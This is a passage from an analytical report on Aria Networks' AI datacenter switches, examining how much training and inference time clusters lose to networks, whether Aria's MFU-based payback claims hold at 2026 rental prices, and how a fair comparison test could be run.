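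A buyer could ask Aria for more specific protections, such as hard limits on each setting, a maximum number of links the software may remove, a trial on a few switches before a wider change, and automatic reversal if jobs slow down. The risk from the interface for outside programs depends on what those programs are permitted to do. A scheduler that can only read the network's state can't misconfigure a switch, but an agent with permission to change settings could, either by mistake or because an attacker had taken control of it.

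Weekly updates add another source of risk. If each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a serious problem, the chance of at least one in a year would be 41 percent with 52 releases and 2 percent with two. This comparison overstates Aria's risk if its weekly releases are much smaller, since a small release has fewer changes that can go wrong and makes a fault easier to trace.

The risk also depends on what Aria updates. An operator could get bad advice from a new version of the language model in the cloud, but installing that version needn't interrupt traffic. Updating a single SONiC container may not interrupt it either, but an update that requires restarting a leaf switch would cut off the 128 accelerators below it from the scale-out network. An operator in the middle of a training run of several weeks would have good reason to postpone such an update until the run ends.

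## How much computing do AI clusters lose to their networks?

On well-tuned training clusters, network faults and congestion seem to waste no more than a few percent of computing time. Badly divided work and software pauses often waste more. Exchanging data can still take a large part of each training step (one update of the model), but how long the chips wait for it depends as much on the model and the communication software as on the switches.

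The most detailed evidence comes from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Meta, which studied their own clusters. All three have skilled network engineers, so their results show the losses that remain after careful tuning. A company with less experience may lose more computing to its network, and could gain more from a product like Aria's.

### Where the time in a training step goes

Some communication takes place while the chips are computing. Engineers call it hidden, and call the rest exposed. Accelerators also wait for stragglers. Hidden communication adds no time of its own, so

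step time = computation + exposed communication + waiting for stragglers

The cluster of 512 accelerators from earlier examples computes for 3 seconds per step, and its gradient exchange adds 0.63 seconds if none of it overlaps with computation. If one server also computes 10 percent more slowly than the others, the rest wait another 0.3 seconds. At peak speed the useful calculations would take 1.5 seconds, so MFU is 1.5 seconds divided by the step time.

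| Change | Step time | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 s | 38% |
| Double the speed of every link | 3.62 s | 41% |
| Replace the slow server | 3.63 s | 41% |
| Hide all communication | 3.30 s | 45% |
| Hide all communication and replace the slow server | 3.00 s | 50% |

Doubling the speed of the whole network gains about as much here as replacing one server. In general, if an improvement removes a fraction x of the step time,

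new MFU = old MFU / (1 − x)

To raise MFU from 40 to 43 percent, an operator has to remove 7 percent of the step.

How much communication stays exposed depends on how the software divides the model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern at Meta. Tensor-parallel exchanges are often fully exposed but stay on the fastest links. Gradient exchanges carry large volumes over long distances but are often well hidden. Pipeline and expert traffic is partly hidden.

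A scale-out network can carry most of the data without causing most of the waiting. In a training run of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model on 2,048 GPUs, *NIXT* (2026) found that 70.4 percent of the bytes traveled only through network cards and 29.6 percent only over NVLink.

Hidden communication still takes up computing capacity, because the communication library uses some of the chip's processing units to copy and add data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the 132 units on each H800 GPU for this work. *HOCCL* (2026) describes software that moves the work to the server's main processor, which sped up training by freeing those units for computing.

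Overlapping a larger share of communication with computation doesn't always shorten each step, either. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) compared ways of dividing a small mixture-of-experts model among accelerators. The version with more overlap had longer steps because it also created much more traffic.

### Measurements of communication time

The highest figures come from *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), which used records of five models a company trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took at most 20 to 55 percent of each training step, depending on the model. Because communication can overlap with computation, a faster network could save no more than that share of the time.

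DeepSeek published a breakdown of a training step for its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs. The step took 19.93 seconds, including 2.06 seconds of "bubble", when some chips in the pipeline had no work because data hadn't yet reached them or had already passed through. Without the bubble, MFU would have been 48.8 percent instead of 43.7. But most of a bubble comes from the order in which the stages work, so a faster switch would barely shorten it. The breakdown doesn't show how much of the other 17.9 seconds the chips spent waiting for communication.

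Zhao and colleagues also compared two layouts of the same cluster's network, one connecting all the accelerators through a single network and the other splitting them among eight separate planes. Steps averaged 19.95 seconds on the single network and 19.93 seconds on the eight planes, a difference within measurement error. Both layouts used InfiniBand and 400-gigabit cards, so this is good evidence that the layout didn't matter, but it doesn't show how a congested network would have performed.

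Their tests of RoCE networks show that poor settings can cause severe slowdowns. With conventional ECMP routing, transfers collided and collective operations ran much slower. Adaptive routing, which spreads packets over several routes, avoided much of this. The tests timed only the collective operations, and the effect on training would depend on how much of that communication was exposed.

Meta achieved the largest gain in these studies from improving communication alone. Si and colleagues replaced Nvidia's NCCL library with their own version, NCCLX, and shortened the training steps of Llama 4 models by up to 12 percent. A 12 percent cut would raise an MFU of 40 percent to about 45 percent. NCCLX writes data into the receiving accelerator's memory without intermediate copies. It also limits how much data can be in transit on each connection, with higher limits for longer distances. In Meta's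 cluster, messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack.

Meta combined this software with better load balancing and new queue settings in its spine switches. Together, these changes reduced the build-up of data in switch buffers tenfold compared with the network that trained Llama 3. This supports Aria's view that operators should tune the network and the workload together. However, Meta's network relies on switches with large buffers and on flow control in the library instead of DCQCN, so Aria's automatic DCQCN tuning would have nothing to adjust there.

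Even after tuning, clusters lose some efficiency as they grow. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. After changes to the model code, communication software and network settings, training reached about 80 percent "strong-scaling efficiency" on 4,096 GPUs. This means that when a job of fixed size was spread over that many GPUs, each did about 80 percent as much work per second as in a small cluster. The network is responsible for only part of the 20 percent loss, because each GPU also has less computation in every step, which leaves less time for communication to overlap with computation.

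### What causes stragglers

ByteDance's study, *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), covers far more jobs than any of these. It examined 3,079 training jobs from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. ByteDance's software recorded when each computation and data transfer started and ended in a sample of training steps. To simulate each job without stragglers, the researchers gave all computations of the same kind their average duration and all transfers of the same kind their median duration, then replayed the job in the same order.

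If T is the simulated time with the original durations and T_ideal is the time without stragglers, the share of computing time wasted is

waste = 1 − T_ideal/T

Stragglers wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours in the study. They made 42.5 percent of jobs at least 10 percent slower, and about 1 percent of jobs lost 45 percent or more of their GPU time. To check the method, the researchers slowed one worker in a test job. The simulator estimated slowdowns of 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98 times, while the measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times.

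Slow computation caused most of the waste, and slow communication caused very little. Three causes were common:

- **Uneven division of the model.** The last group of chips in a pipeline also has to calculate the model's error, which took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer in one test. This last stage caused most of the slowdown in 39.3 percent of jobs. Moving layers between stages by hand sped up the test job by 9.9 percent.
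- **Uneven data.** The work in a model's attention layers grows with the square of the text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of this computation as 32 texts of 1,000. Such imbalances affected 21.4 percent of jobs. Sharing out the texts more evenly raised one job's throughput by 23.9 percent.
- **Software pauses.** Python, the language that controls the training, occasionally stops to clear unused memory. Each pause can last hundreds of milliseconds, and workers pause at different times. Making them all pause together sped up one job by 12.6 percent.

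Faulty or misconfigured machines were rarely the main cause. Problems with a few workers explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7 percent of the slow jobs (unrelated to Aria's 1.7 percent, discussed below). But these jobs took 3.04 times as long as they should have, compared with an average of 1.28 times for slow jobs.

These results probably understate how much computing a cluster loses to an ordinary network. An earlier study, FALCON, examined a shared cluster and attributed more of the slowdowns to communication. Lin and colleagues say the results differ because ByteDance used dedicated clusters, gave them more network capacity than they needed and tuned them carefully to prevent congestion.

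Their method also measures how much transfers differ from the median, so the simulation would find no waste on a network where every transfer was equally slow. The researchers also had to discard many records, leaving 38.2 percent of jobs and 56.4 percent of GPU-hours. They excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times, some of which may have had serious hardware problems.

Newer studies describe faults that slow jobs by very different amounts. *ARGUS* (2026) reports on a job with about 4,000 GPUs whose steps slowed from about 4 seconds to more than 200. Slow computation on a few machines caused the delay, and normal speed returned once operators removed them. In *Guard* (2026), repairing a degraded communication path cut the step time from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds, or 3.4 percent. Correcting a setting on the servers' main processors raised training speed by up to 15 percent.

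Such faults can last a long time because nothing stops working. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs whose operators didn't record the speed of each step. They found slow servers only when they noticed one training session running more slowly than another.

A network product can help find these machines even when the network isn't at fault. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) notes that network measurements alone can reveal many kinds of straggler, because healthy machines alternate between sending at full speed and waiting, while the slow one never fills its link. The time an operator saves by removing such a machine is a benefit of telemetry, but the old network didn't cause the delay.

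### How much time failures cost

When a machine fails completely, operators usually stop the whole job, replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint. MFU measured during normal steps leaves out this lost time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs made progress 95 to 97 percent of the time.

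Switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of that job's interruptions, far fewer than the accelerators' memory (22.9 percent) or faults in devices attached to the servers' internal PCIe links (18 percent). If each interruption wasted about the same amount of time, switch and cable failures wasted only about 0.2 percent of the job's time. Another 9 percent of interruptions happened when the communication library timed out, and some of these may also have started in the network. Even if all of them did, the total loss from the network would be below 1 percent.

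Failures take up a larger share of training time as clusters grow. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta estimated one failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving as little as 8 minutes of training, or 44 percent of the time. If 5.3 percent of those failures also came from switches and cables, preventing them would lengthen the interval to 19 minutes and raise the share to about 47 percent. Meta gained far more by changing its software to divide the cluster into groups, so that the others can keep training while one restarts. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent.

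The problem predates clusters of that size. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

### Aria's figures for training

Karam told Network World that MFU in training typically falls between 33 and 45 percent. Published results are similar. The cloud company Lambda lists 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3 405B, 46 percent for Google's PaLM and up to 47 percent for Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. The newer DeepSeek-V3 reached 43.7 percent, also within Aria's range.

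As the 512-accelerator example showed, much of the missing capacity is lost inside the chips, not in the network. Chips have to move data within their own memory and perform operations that their fastest circuits can't handle.

Comparing MFU between companies is also difficult because they calculate it differently. For the same DeepSeek-V3 run, Zhao and colleagues give 43.7 percent counting all the calculations in the model's attention layers and 38.9 percent leaving out the half that the model doesn't need. That difference of almost 5 percentage points is larger than the effect of many network faults. DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic but calculated MFU using the chip's 16-bit peak. Using the 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high, would have given a much lower MFU.

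Aria's other training figure concerns a single faulty part. Karam said that one bad network card in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators can reduce MFU by 1.7 percent during an all-reduce. The effect of such a card depends mainly on how much of the all-reduce is exposed. Let f be the exposed all-reduce's share of the step, and s the factor by which the card slows it. If the longer exchange gains no extra overlap with computation, then

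relative fall in MFU = f(s − 1) / (1 + f(s − 1))

When a card runs at half speed, s is 2, and MFU falls by 1.7 percent if the exposed all-reduce takes about 1.7 percent of the step. In the 512-accelerator example, it takes 17 percent of the step, so the same fault would reduce MFU by 15 percent.

Aria's figure is therefore plausible and could even be low for some jobs. Network World doesn't specify whether Karam meant a relative fall of 1.7 percent or a drop of 1.7 percentage points, which from an MFU of 40 percent would be a relative fall of 4.3 percent. The figure also isn't a measure of how much a cluster loses in a year. If a card like this went unnoticed for 10 days, a 1.7 percent fall would reduce the year's output by about 0.05 percent. The cluster would lose more if it had several bad cards, or one that went unnoticed for months.

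The faulty part in this example is also a network card rather than a switch, so Aria's software could help find it but couldn't repair it.

### What better switches and tuning can recover

| Cause of lost time | Measured example | What a better switch or network tuning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding transfers | Severe drop in collective speed with ECMP (Zhao and colleagues) | Recover much of the loss by spreading traffic |
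| Degraded communication path | Steps of 8.7 s instead of 8.4 s (*Guard*) | Route around it, if another path exists |
| Inefficient communication library | Steps up to 12% shorter after replacement (Si and colleagues) | Little without changes to the library |
| Slow accelerator or server | Steps of over 200 s instead of 4 s (*ARGUS*) | Help find it |
| Pipeline bubble | 2.06 s of a 19.93 s step (Zhao and colleagues) | Almost nothing |
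| Uneven model or data | Gains of 9.9% and 23.9% in single jobs after rebalancing (Lin and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Python pauses | Gain of 12.6% in one job (Lin and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Hardware failures | 3–5% of time at 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | Prevent the small share from switches and cables |

The examples come from different clusters, so their losses can't be meaningfully added. An operator can find the most a faster network could add to its own cluster's output by measuring exposed communication, the time processors spend waiting for the network instead of computing. If that takes 5 percent of each training step, even an infinitely fast network would increase output by only 5.3 percent, not counting gains from any stragglers or failures that the network's software helped to fix.

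### Why MFU is a poor measure of inference

Karam also said that MFU in inference is often below 30 percent. During decode, that would be normal even on a perfect network, because memory speed sets the limit.

To produce a token, the chip must read every parameter the model uses from memory, but it performs only about two calculations with each. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, that is enough for 3.35 trillion calculations per second, or 0.3 percent of the chip's peak of about 10^15. Serving 32 requests together lets the chip use each parameter it reads 32 times, which raises the limit to about 11 percent. Reaching 30 percent would take about 90 requests. The real limits are lower because the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each request.

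SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* therefore recommends memory bandwidth utilization as the more accurate measure for generating tokens. MFU is much higher during prefill, so an average over both phases depends on the relative length of prompts and answers. A service's MFU could fall simply because users started asking for longer answers.

Software can also greatly change performance on the same hardware. SemiAnalysis lists a case in which the throughput of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model on AMD's MI355X rose 110.5-fold in 26 days, so the early software must have been very inefficient. A low figure for inference is therefore weak evidence of a network problem unless the operator has ruled out software as the cause.

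### Network limits on writing speed

The network can still limit how fast a mixture-of-experts model writes, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated this limit for DeepSeek-V3 with 400-gigabit cards. Each device processes 32 tokens at a time and sends each to nine experts. A token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

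(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 gigabytes per second = 121 microseconds

Two batches take turns computing and communicating, so each layer needs at least 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. The theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second on scale-up links that carry 900 gigabytes per second.

Tuning a scale-out network could bring a real system closer to the limit of 67 tokens per second, but it couldn't raise that limit. DeepSeek increased generation speed 1.8-fold by training its model to predict an additional token at each step.

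Preparing the messages can take longer than sending them. Si and colleagues timed a small exchange of this kind among 32 servers. Coordinating the senders and receivers took half of the time, issuing the transfers took 20 percent, and waiting for the data to arrive took the remaining 30 percent. A perfect network would therefore have saved less than a third of the time.

Meta reduced the preparation and stopped sending padding, the filler data in the unused space of each message. With 16 servers, a batch of 128 and one expert per token, the time for a decoding step fell from 44.5 to 19.4 milliseconds. Across all the multi-server tests, the improvement was roughly 15 to 80 percent. Some of this gain came from sending less data over the network, but none required different switches.

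### Network delay between prefill and decode

*NetKV* (2026) describes transferring the key-value cache as the main overhead of running prefill and decode on separate machines. The transfer time depends on the model, the prompt and the link.

The cache of Llama 3 70B is 1.3 gigabytes for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). Moving it at 50 gigabytes per second takes 26 milliseconds, which is 13 percent of a 200-millisecond target for showing the first token. Moving it over NVLink would take 1.4 milliseconds. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to 0.27 gigabytes, which takes about 5 milliseconds to move on the slower link. Transfers take much longer with long prompts and older networks. In an example from *Lynx* (2026), a 23.5-gigabyte cache takes about 2 seconds to move on a 100-gigabit connection.

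Operators can avoid most of the transfer delay by sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready, while the prefill machine works on the next layer. Only the last layer's transfer then adds a delay. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters, *BridgeKV* (2026) calculates that this delay would be 0.08 milliseconds over InfiniBand.

That estimate assumes each layer takes at least as long to compute as to send. This often wasn't true of the Alibaba application described earlier, whose transfers typically took longer than prefill. Smaller caches may not reduce a busy service's total traffic, because the operator can use the freed capacity to serve more requests.

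Measured delays can also have little to do with switches. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested the popular inference software vLLM on eight AMD GPUs in a single server, with four for prefill and four for decode. Transferring the cache within the server imposed an average overhead of 1.4 times on throughput and 1.9 times on the wait for the first token. The overhead was usually larger for short prompts because they involve less computation that can overlap with the transfer.

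Whether the split saves time depends on how much it speeds up prefill or decoding. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modeled a small Llama model with prefill on Nvidia's A100 and decode on Groq's chips, connected at 25 or 100 gigabits per second. Compared with using only Groq's chips, the faster prefill saved at least 2 milliseconds per prompt token, while the transfer added at most 0.21. Compared with using only the A100, the transfer sometimes took more time than the faster decoding saved, which is most likely when the prompt is long and the answer is short.

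Better network information could help a service choose where to send each cache. *NetKV* proposes selecting the decode machine based on its distance from the prefill machine and the current state of the network, which earlier systems didn't consider for each request. Aria's interface for outside programs could supply such data to the software that distributes requests. The benefit would be greatest when several decode machines are free but some routes to them are congested. If every decode machine is busy, a request has to wait for one however quickly the network could deliver its cache.

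## Would Aria's network pay for itself?

Aria's network would pay for itself in about a year and a half if it raised MFU as much as Aria assumes in its example and the buyer earned money from every extra calculation. Both assumptions are doubtful. Well-run clusters may not lose enough time to their networks to gain that much, and many of Aria's likely customers rent out accelerators by the hour, so a faster network mainly helps their tenants.

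### How Aria gets its numbers

Aria has given two worked examples. Both assume that revenue rises in proportion to MFU:

extra revenue = revenue × (gain in MFU / starting MFU)

The calculator on Aria Networks' website starts at an MFU of 43 percent and adds an improvement of "3.0%". It shows token efficiency rising by 7.0 percent, which is 3/43, so the improvement must be 3 percentage points. The extra revenue is $4.4 million a year, and the network costs $6.5 million. In the other example, which Network World reported, the same improvement in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators increases revenue by $49.8 million a year, or 7.9 percent.

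| | Website | Network World |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 1,000 (inferred) | 10,000 |
| Starting MFU | 43% | 38% (inferred) |
| Gain in MFU | 3 points | 3 points |
| Extra revenue per year | $4.4 million | $49.8 million |
| Increase in revenue | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Total revenue before the gain (inferred) | $63 million | $630 million |

Revenue in the larger example is about $63,000 per accelerator per year, or $7.20 an hour. If the website example uses the same rate, it has about 1,000 accelerators. That count is an inference, but $7.20 for every hour of the year reproduces both of Aria's published revenue gains exactly.

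Network World describes the calculation as based on "prevailing token pricing". But at fixed token prices, an accelerator running at 43 percent MFU would earn 13 percent more than one at 38 percent. The calculation uses the same $7.20 for both, which looks more like rent than token revenue. It also assumes that the operator sells every hour of the year.

### Does a 1 percent gain cover the cost?

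In its April press release, Aria Networks claimed that a 1 percent improvement in MFU recoups the entire cost of the network, but it didn't say how long that would take. On the website's numbers, one percentage point is worth $1.47 million a year, so it takes 4.4 years to recoup $6.5 million. A relative gain of 1 percent, from 43 to 43.43 percent, is worth $0.63 million a year, so recouping the same amount takes about ten years.

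The calculator also shows that a gain of 0.9 points covers the network's cost over five years, which is probably where the press release's claim comes from. Matt Free, who works in sales at Aria, said in *Building the AI Factory* (2026), a podcast by EPS Global, which distributes Aria's products, that a 1 percent improvement can pay for the network for five years. The claim is therefore correct for one percentage point over five years, on Aria's assumptions. Recouping the cost in one year would require each accelerator to earn about $32 an hour.

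Free also said that a 1 percent improvement can increase revenue by 5 to 6 percent. Aria's formula gives an increase of 2.3 percent when MFU rises from 43 to 44 percent. A one-point gain would add 5 to 6 percent only if MFU started at 17 to 20 percent, far below the 33 to 45 percent that Karam calls typical for training.

### How hard it is to gain three points

Raising MFU from 43 to 46 percent requires cutting the time each training step takes by 6.5 percent (1 − 43/46). If a cluster spends less than 6.5 percent of its training time waiting for the network, Aria can't achieve this unless its software also finds slow servers or prevents failures.

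The cluster of 512 accelerators from earlier sections waits longer, because none of its gradient exchange overlaps with computation. Shortening its 3.63-second step by 6.5 percent would require cutting the exchange from 0.63 seconds to 0.39. But the exchange already uses every link at full speed, so better settings can't shorten it that much.

Aria's network could pay for itself by repairing faults. When one link in that cluster runs at half speed, each step takes 4.26 seconds, and removing the link restores nearly all of the lost output. But to average a 6.5 percent saving over a year, the software would have to prevent a fault of this size that would otherwise have lasted more than five months. Aria's calculator counts the full gain every day.

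A smaller gain is easier to achieve. Going from 43 to 44 percent requires shortening the step by 2.3 percent, and a gain of half a point requires shortening it by 1.1 percent.

### The same sum at late 2026 prices

Rental prices vary widely by chip. An index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For Nvidia's newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices in late November of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

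The table shows how many years the network would take to pay for itself at those prices. It assumes a starting MFU of 43 percent, a network cost of $6,500 per accelerator (Aria's $6.5 million divided by an inferred 1,000 accelerators), and an owner who receives the whole gain and sells every available hour.

| Price per accelerator-hour | 3-point gain | 1-point gain | Half-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
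| $2.74 (H100) | 3.9 years | 11.6 years | 23 years |
| $7.20 (Aria's implied rate) | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| $9.52 (B200) | 1.1 years | 3.4 years | 6.7 years |
| $10.85 (B300) | 1.0 year | 2.9 years | 5.9 years |

The H100 row is probably too pessimistic, since older accelerators usually have slower and cheaper networks. Hedgehog, which sells network software based on SONiC, uses a price of $3,900 for an InfiniBand network, apparently per GPU. At that price, a three-point gain on H100s would pay for the network in 2.3 years, and a one-point gain would do so in 7 years.

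The rows for newer chips may be too optimistic, because those chips' rental prices may not last. B200 spot prices rose 28 percent from May to November, according to *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, while prices for two-year contracts rose only 14 percent. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

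Then the market weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. SemiAnalysis said that rental contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10 percent in November, according to *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026), an AI-written item on the Chinese financial site 金融界. A 10 percent fall in price lengthens every payback period by 11 percent, as does leaving a tenth of the hours unsold.

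The length of the rental contract matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the revenue per megawatt that data center operators report. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year, while five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The article also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt.

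If the network makes up 12.5 percent of that cost, the middle of Aria's range, it costs $6.25 million per megawatt. A three-point gain would pay for it in 2.2 years at the short-term price, but in 4.8 to 9.2 years on the five-year contracts. A one-point gain would take 6.7 years even at the short-term price. These estimates may be too high, because Huang's figure may include buildings and power equipment that Aria leaves out of a cluster's cost. Karam also gave a wider range of 5 to 15 percent for the network's share in his interview with theCUBE.

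### Who receives the gain

Suppose a tenant rents 1,000 accelerators at $7.20 an hour each for a 100-day training run, which costs $17.3 million. If a better network raises MFU from 43 to 46 percent, the run takes 93.5 days and the tenant pays $1.1 million less. The neocloud that bought the network loses that $1.1 million unless it finds another tenant for the remaining six and a half days. If the tenant has reserved the cluster for a year, the neocloud's revenue stays the same and the tenant gets 7 percent more work done.

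To benefit, the neocloud has to charge more or rent out more hours. Over five years, a network costing $6,500 per accelerator comes to about 15 cents per accelerator-hour. Raising the $7.20 hourly price by 2 percent would cover that, as would renting out 2 percent more hours. The three-point gain is worth about 50 cents an hour to the tenant, so both the neocloud and the tenant could profit.

But tenants may not pay extra for a benefit they can't easily verify. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was 79 cents above the transaction index, so a 15-cent premium would be hard to spot. A neocloud that has signed five-year contracts generally can't raise its price until they end.

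Independent ratings could help tenants recognize a better network. Hedgehog argues in a guide to network planning that customers test networks aggressively and that a good score in ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, brings in revenue. Hedgehog sells networks, so it benefits if neoclouds believe this.

Elon Musk gave the idea some support in response to SemiAnalysis's figures. According to 金融界, he said rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising sharply, while prices were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 accelerators whose users don't need much network speed. His company SpaceX rents out computing capacity and was looking for more to rent, so he has an interest in how people see these prices. His comparison also combines size with network speed. Even if buyers pay extra for speed, another company's fast network might earn the same premium.

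A neocloud may gain more from opening a cluster sooner. Karam told Pulse 2.0 that Aria's embedded engineers shorten the time before a data center earns revenue. In the website example, 1,000 accelerators earn $1.2 million a week, so opening five or six weeks earlier would bring in as much as the network costs. This benefit goes directly to the owner and doesn't depend on MFU. But it exists only if the network is delaying the opening, and Free expects power and optical parts to be the main bottlenecks.

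Aria's assumption that more output means more revenue fits companies that sell tokens better. They can also earn much more per accelerator than companies that rent them out. Nvidia's *What ROI model should a finance director use when evaluating accelerator platforms* (2026) claims that a $5 million GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, generates $75 million in token revenue. Spread over five years, that would be almost $24 per GPU-hour, and a one-point gain would pay for a $6,500 network in about 16 months. Nvidia is advertising its own product, and its figure assumes that customers buy all those tokens.

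If users don't buy the extra output, the seller can only use the gain to serve the same demand with fewer accelerators. About 935 could then do the work of 1,000, which saves money if the seller hasn't bought the other 65 yet or can rent them out. If competing sellers get the same improvement, they may pass much of the gain to their users by cutting prices.

An AI developer that trains models on its own cluster receives the whole gain, but as earlier results or a smaller bill rather than revenue. It can use Aria's formula by replacing revenue with what it would pay for the extra computing.

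### Compared with which network?

Aria's calculator weighs the benefit of a better network against its full price. But a cluster can't work without a network, so a buyer would have to pay for one anyway. The relevant cost is the difference between Aria's price and a competitor's.

This correction helps Aria. If its network costs no more than the alternative, any gain is worth having. Otherwise, the increase in output needed to break even is

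required gain = price difference / (years of use × annual revenue)

A network that costs $650 more per accelerator than a rival's would recover the difference over five years if it increased output by only 0.2 percent at $7.20 per accelerator-hour, or 0.5 percent at the H100's $2.74. Aria's network could therefore be a good purchase even if its gain were well below three points.

The benefit needs the same correction, but here it weakens the argument for Aria. An operator that replaces a badly configured network may gain several points of MFU, but it might have gained most of them by hiring an expert to tune the old one. Only the improvement over a well-tuned rival network justifies paying more for Aria.

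Most of the benefit that Hedgehog calculates for its network comes from one assumption about the baseline. In a comparison for a 1,024-GPU cluster, Hedgehog assumes that a network the operator builds itself lowers MFU by 15 points, while Hedgehog's doesn't lower it at all. It also assumes that collective operations run at about 60 percent of the links' full speed on the operator's network and 95 to 98 percent on its own. In the 512-accelerator example, that difference in speed would change MFU by about 4 points if communication and computation didn't overlap, and by as little as zero if they overlapped fully.

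Aria hasn't published a measured gain over any baseline. Karam told Pulse 2.0 that Aria is careful about protecting customers' production data. He also said in the interview that managed inference providers say Aria's approach "has the potential" to give them measurable savings, which is weaker than the testimonial in the April press release.

### A test that would measure the difference

A fair test would use two equal groups of servers with the same accelerators, network cards and firmware. One group would use Aria's switches and the other a rival's, both with the same Tomahawk chip, port layout, cables and transceivers. Both groups would run the same version of a model, with the same data and communication library.

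Before the test, engineers would have to remove ordinary faults from both networks. Arista (2026) lists common ones in a presentation on building AI data centers, including incorrect cabling, dirty optics, mismatched network card settings and poorly tuned switch buffers. Arista estimates that a cluster of 8,000 accelerators has 16,000 to 20,000 optical parts, and a few dirty connectors in one group could easily distort the result.

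Testing Aria against several alternatives would separate the sources of any improvement:

| Alternative | What Aria's lead over it would measure |
|---|---|
| Rival switches with default settings | The benefit to an operator that doesn't tune its network |
| Rival switches tuned by experts, with as many hours of work as Aria's engineers spend | The advantage over a well-run competitor |
| Aria's switches with automatic changes turned off | The contribution of the automation |

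The main result should be useful output, measured as training steps completed per day or tokens per second at a fixed response time. Network bandwidth and queue lengths can help explain a difference in output, but they can't substitute for measuring output itself. Time lost to failures should count too, since Aria says its software prevents some of them.

If random variation is the only problem and steps vary independently by about 1 percent, 200 steps on each network are enough to detect a 0.2 percent difference, which takes about 12 minutes at 3.63 seconds per step. Differences between the servers are a bigger problem, because one slow accelerator could delay its group by far more than 0.2 percent. The testers should therefore swap the networks between the two groups several times and average the results.

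Much of what Aria sells is the ability to find faults that develop over months, which a short test on healthy equipment would miss. The testers could add hidden faults, as in the diagnosis test suggested earlier, and measure how much output each network lost before it recovered. The operator would also need its own records of how often such faults occur. If they last ten days a year, software that saves 15 percent of output during a fault adds only 0.4 percent to the year's output. At $7.20 an hour per accelerator, that would still justify paying about $1,300 more per accelerator over five years.

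## Who competes with Aria, and on what terms?

Aria competes with several newer companies and with Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, which sell AI networks on a scale no startup can match. Its best opportunity is with neoclouds. They usually have fewer network engineers than the largest cloud companies, so Aria's software and staff are worth more to them, though their orders depend more on borrowed money.

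### The size of the market

Annual spending on switches for AI back-end networks will pass $100 billion by 2030, according to Dell’Oro Group's *AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030* (2026). The forecast covers scale-up, scale-out and scale-across networks, so Aria's main market, scale-out, is only part of it.

IDC's *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026) puts sales of all data center Ethernet switches at $9.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up 63 percent from a year earlier. Four such quarters would total about $40 billion, including switches not used for AI. If back-end switches made up half of that, their sales would have to grow about 38 percent a year to reach $100 billion in 2030.

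Growth has been much faster than that so far. Dell'Oro Group reports that Ethernet switch sales for AI back-end networks more than tripled in 2025. AI network switch sales then more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digital IT News' *Dell’Oro Group Report*.

Narcisi cites a larger figure, a "$200 billion AI networking market", in a profile of the startup Eridu, but gives no year and doesn't define the market. That figure could include network cards, transceivers and cables as well as switches, so Dell'Oro's narrower forecast is a better guide to what Aria could sell. One percent of $100 billion is $1 billion, or about 154 networks at the $6.5 million price in Aria's website example.

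### What the largest suppliers sell

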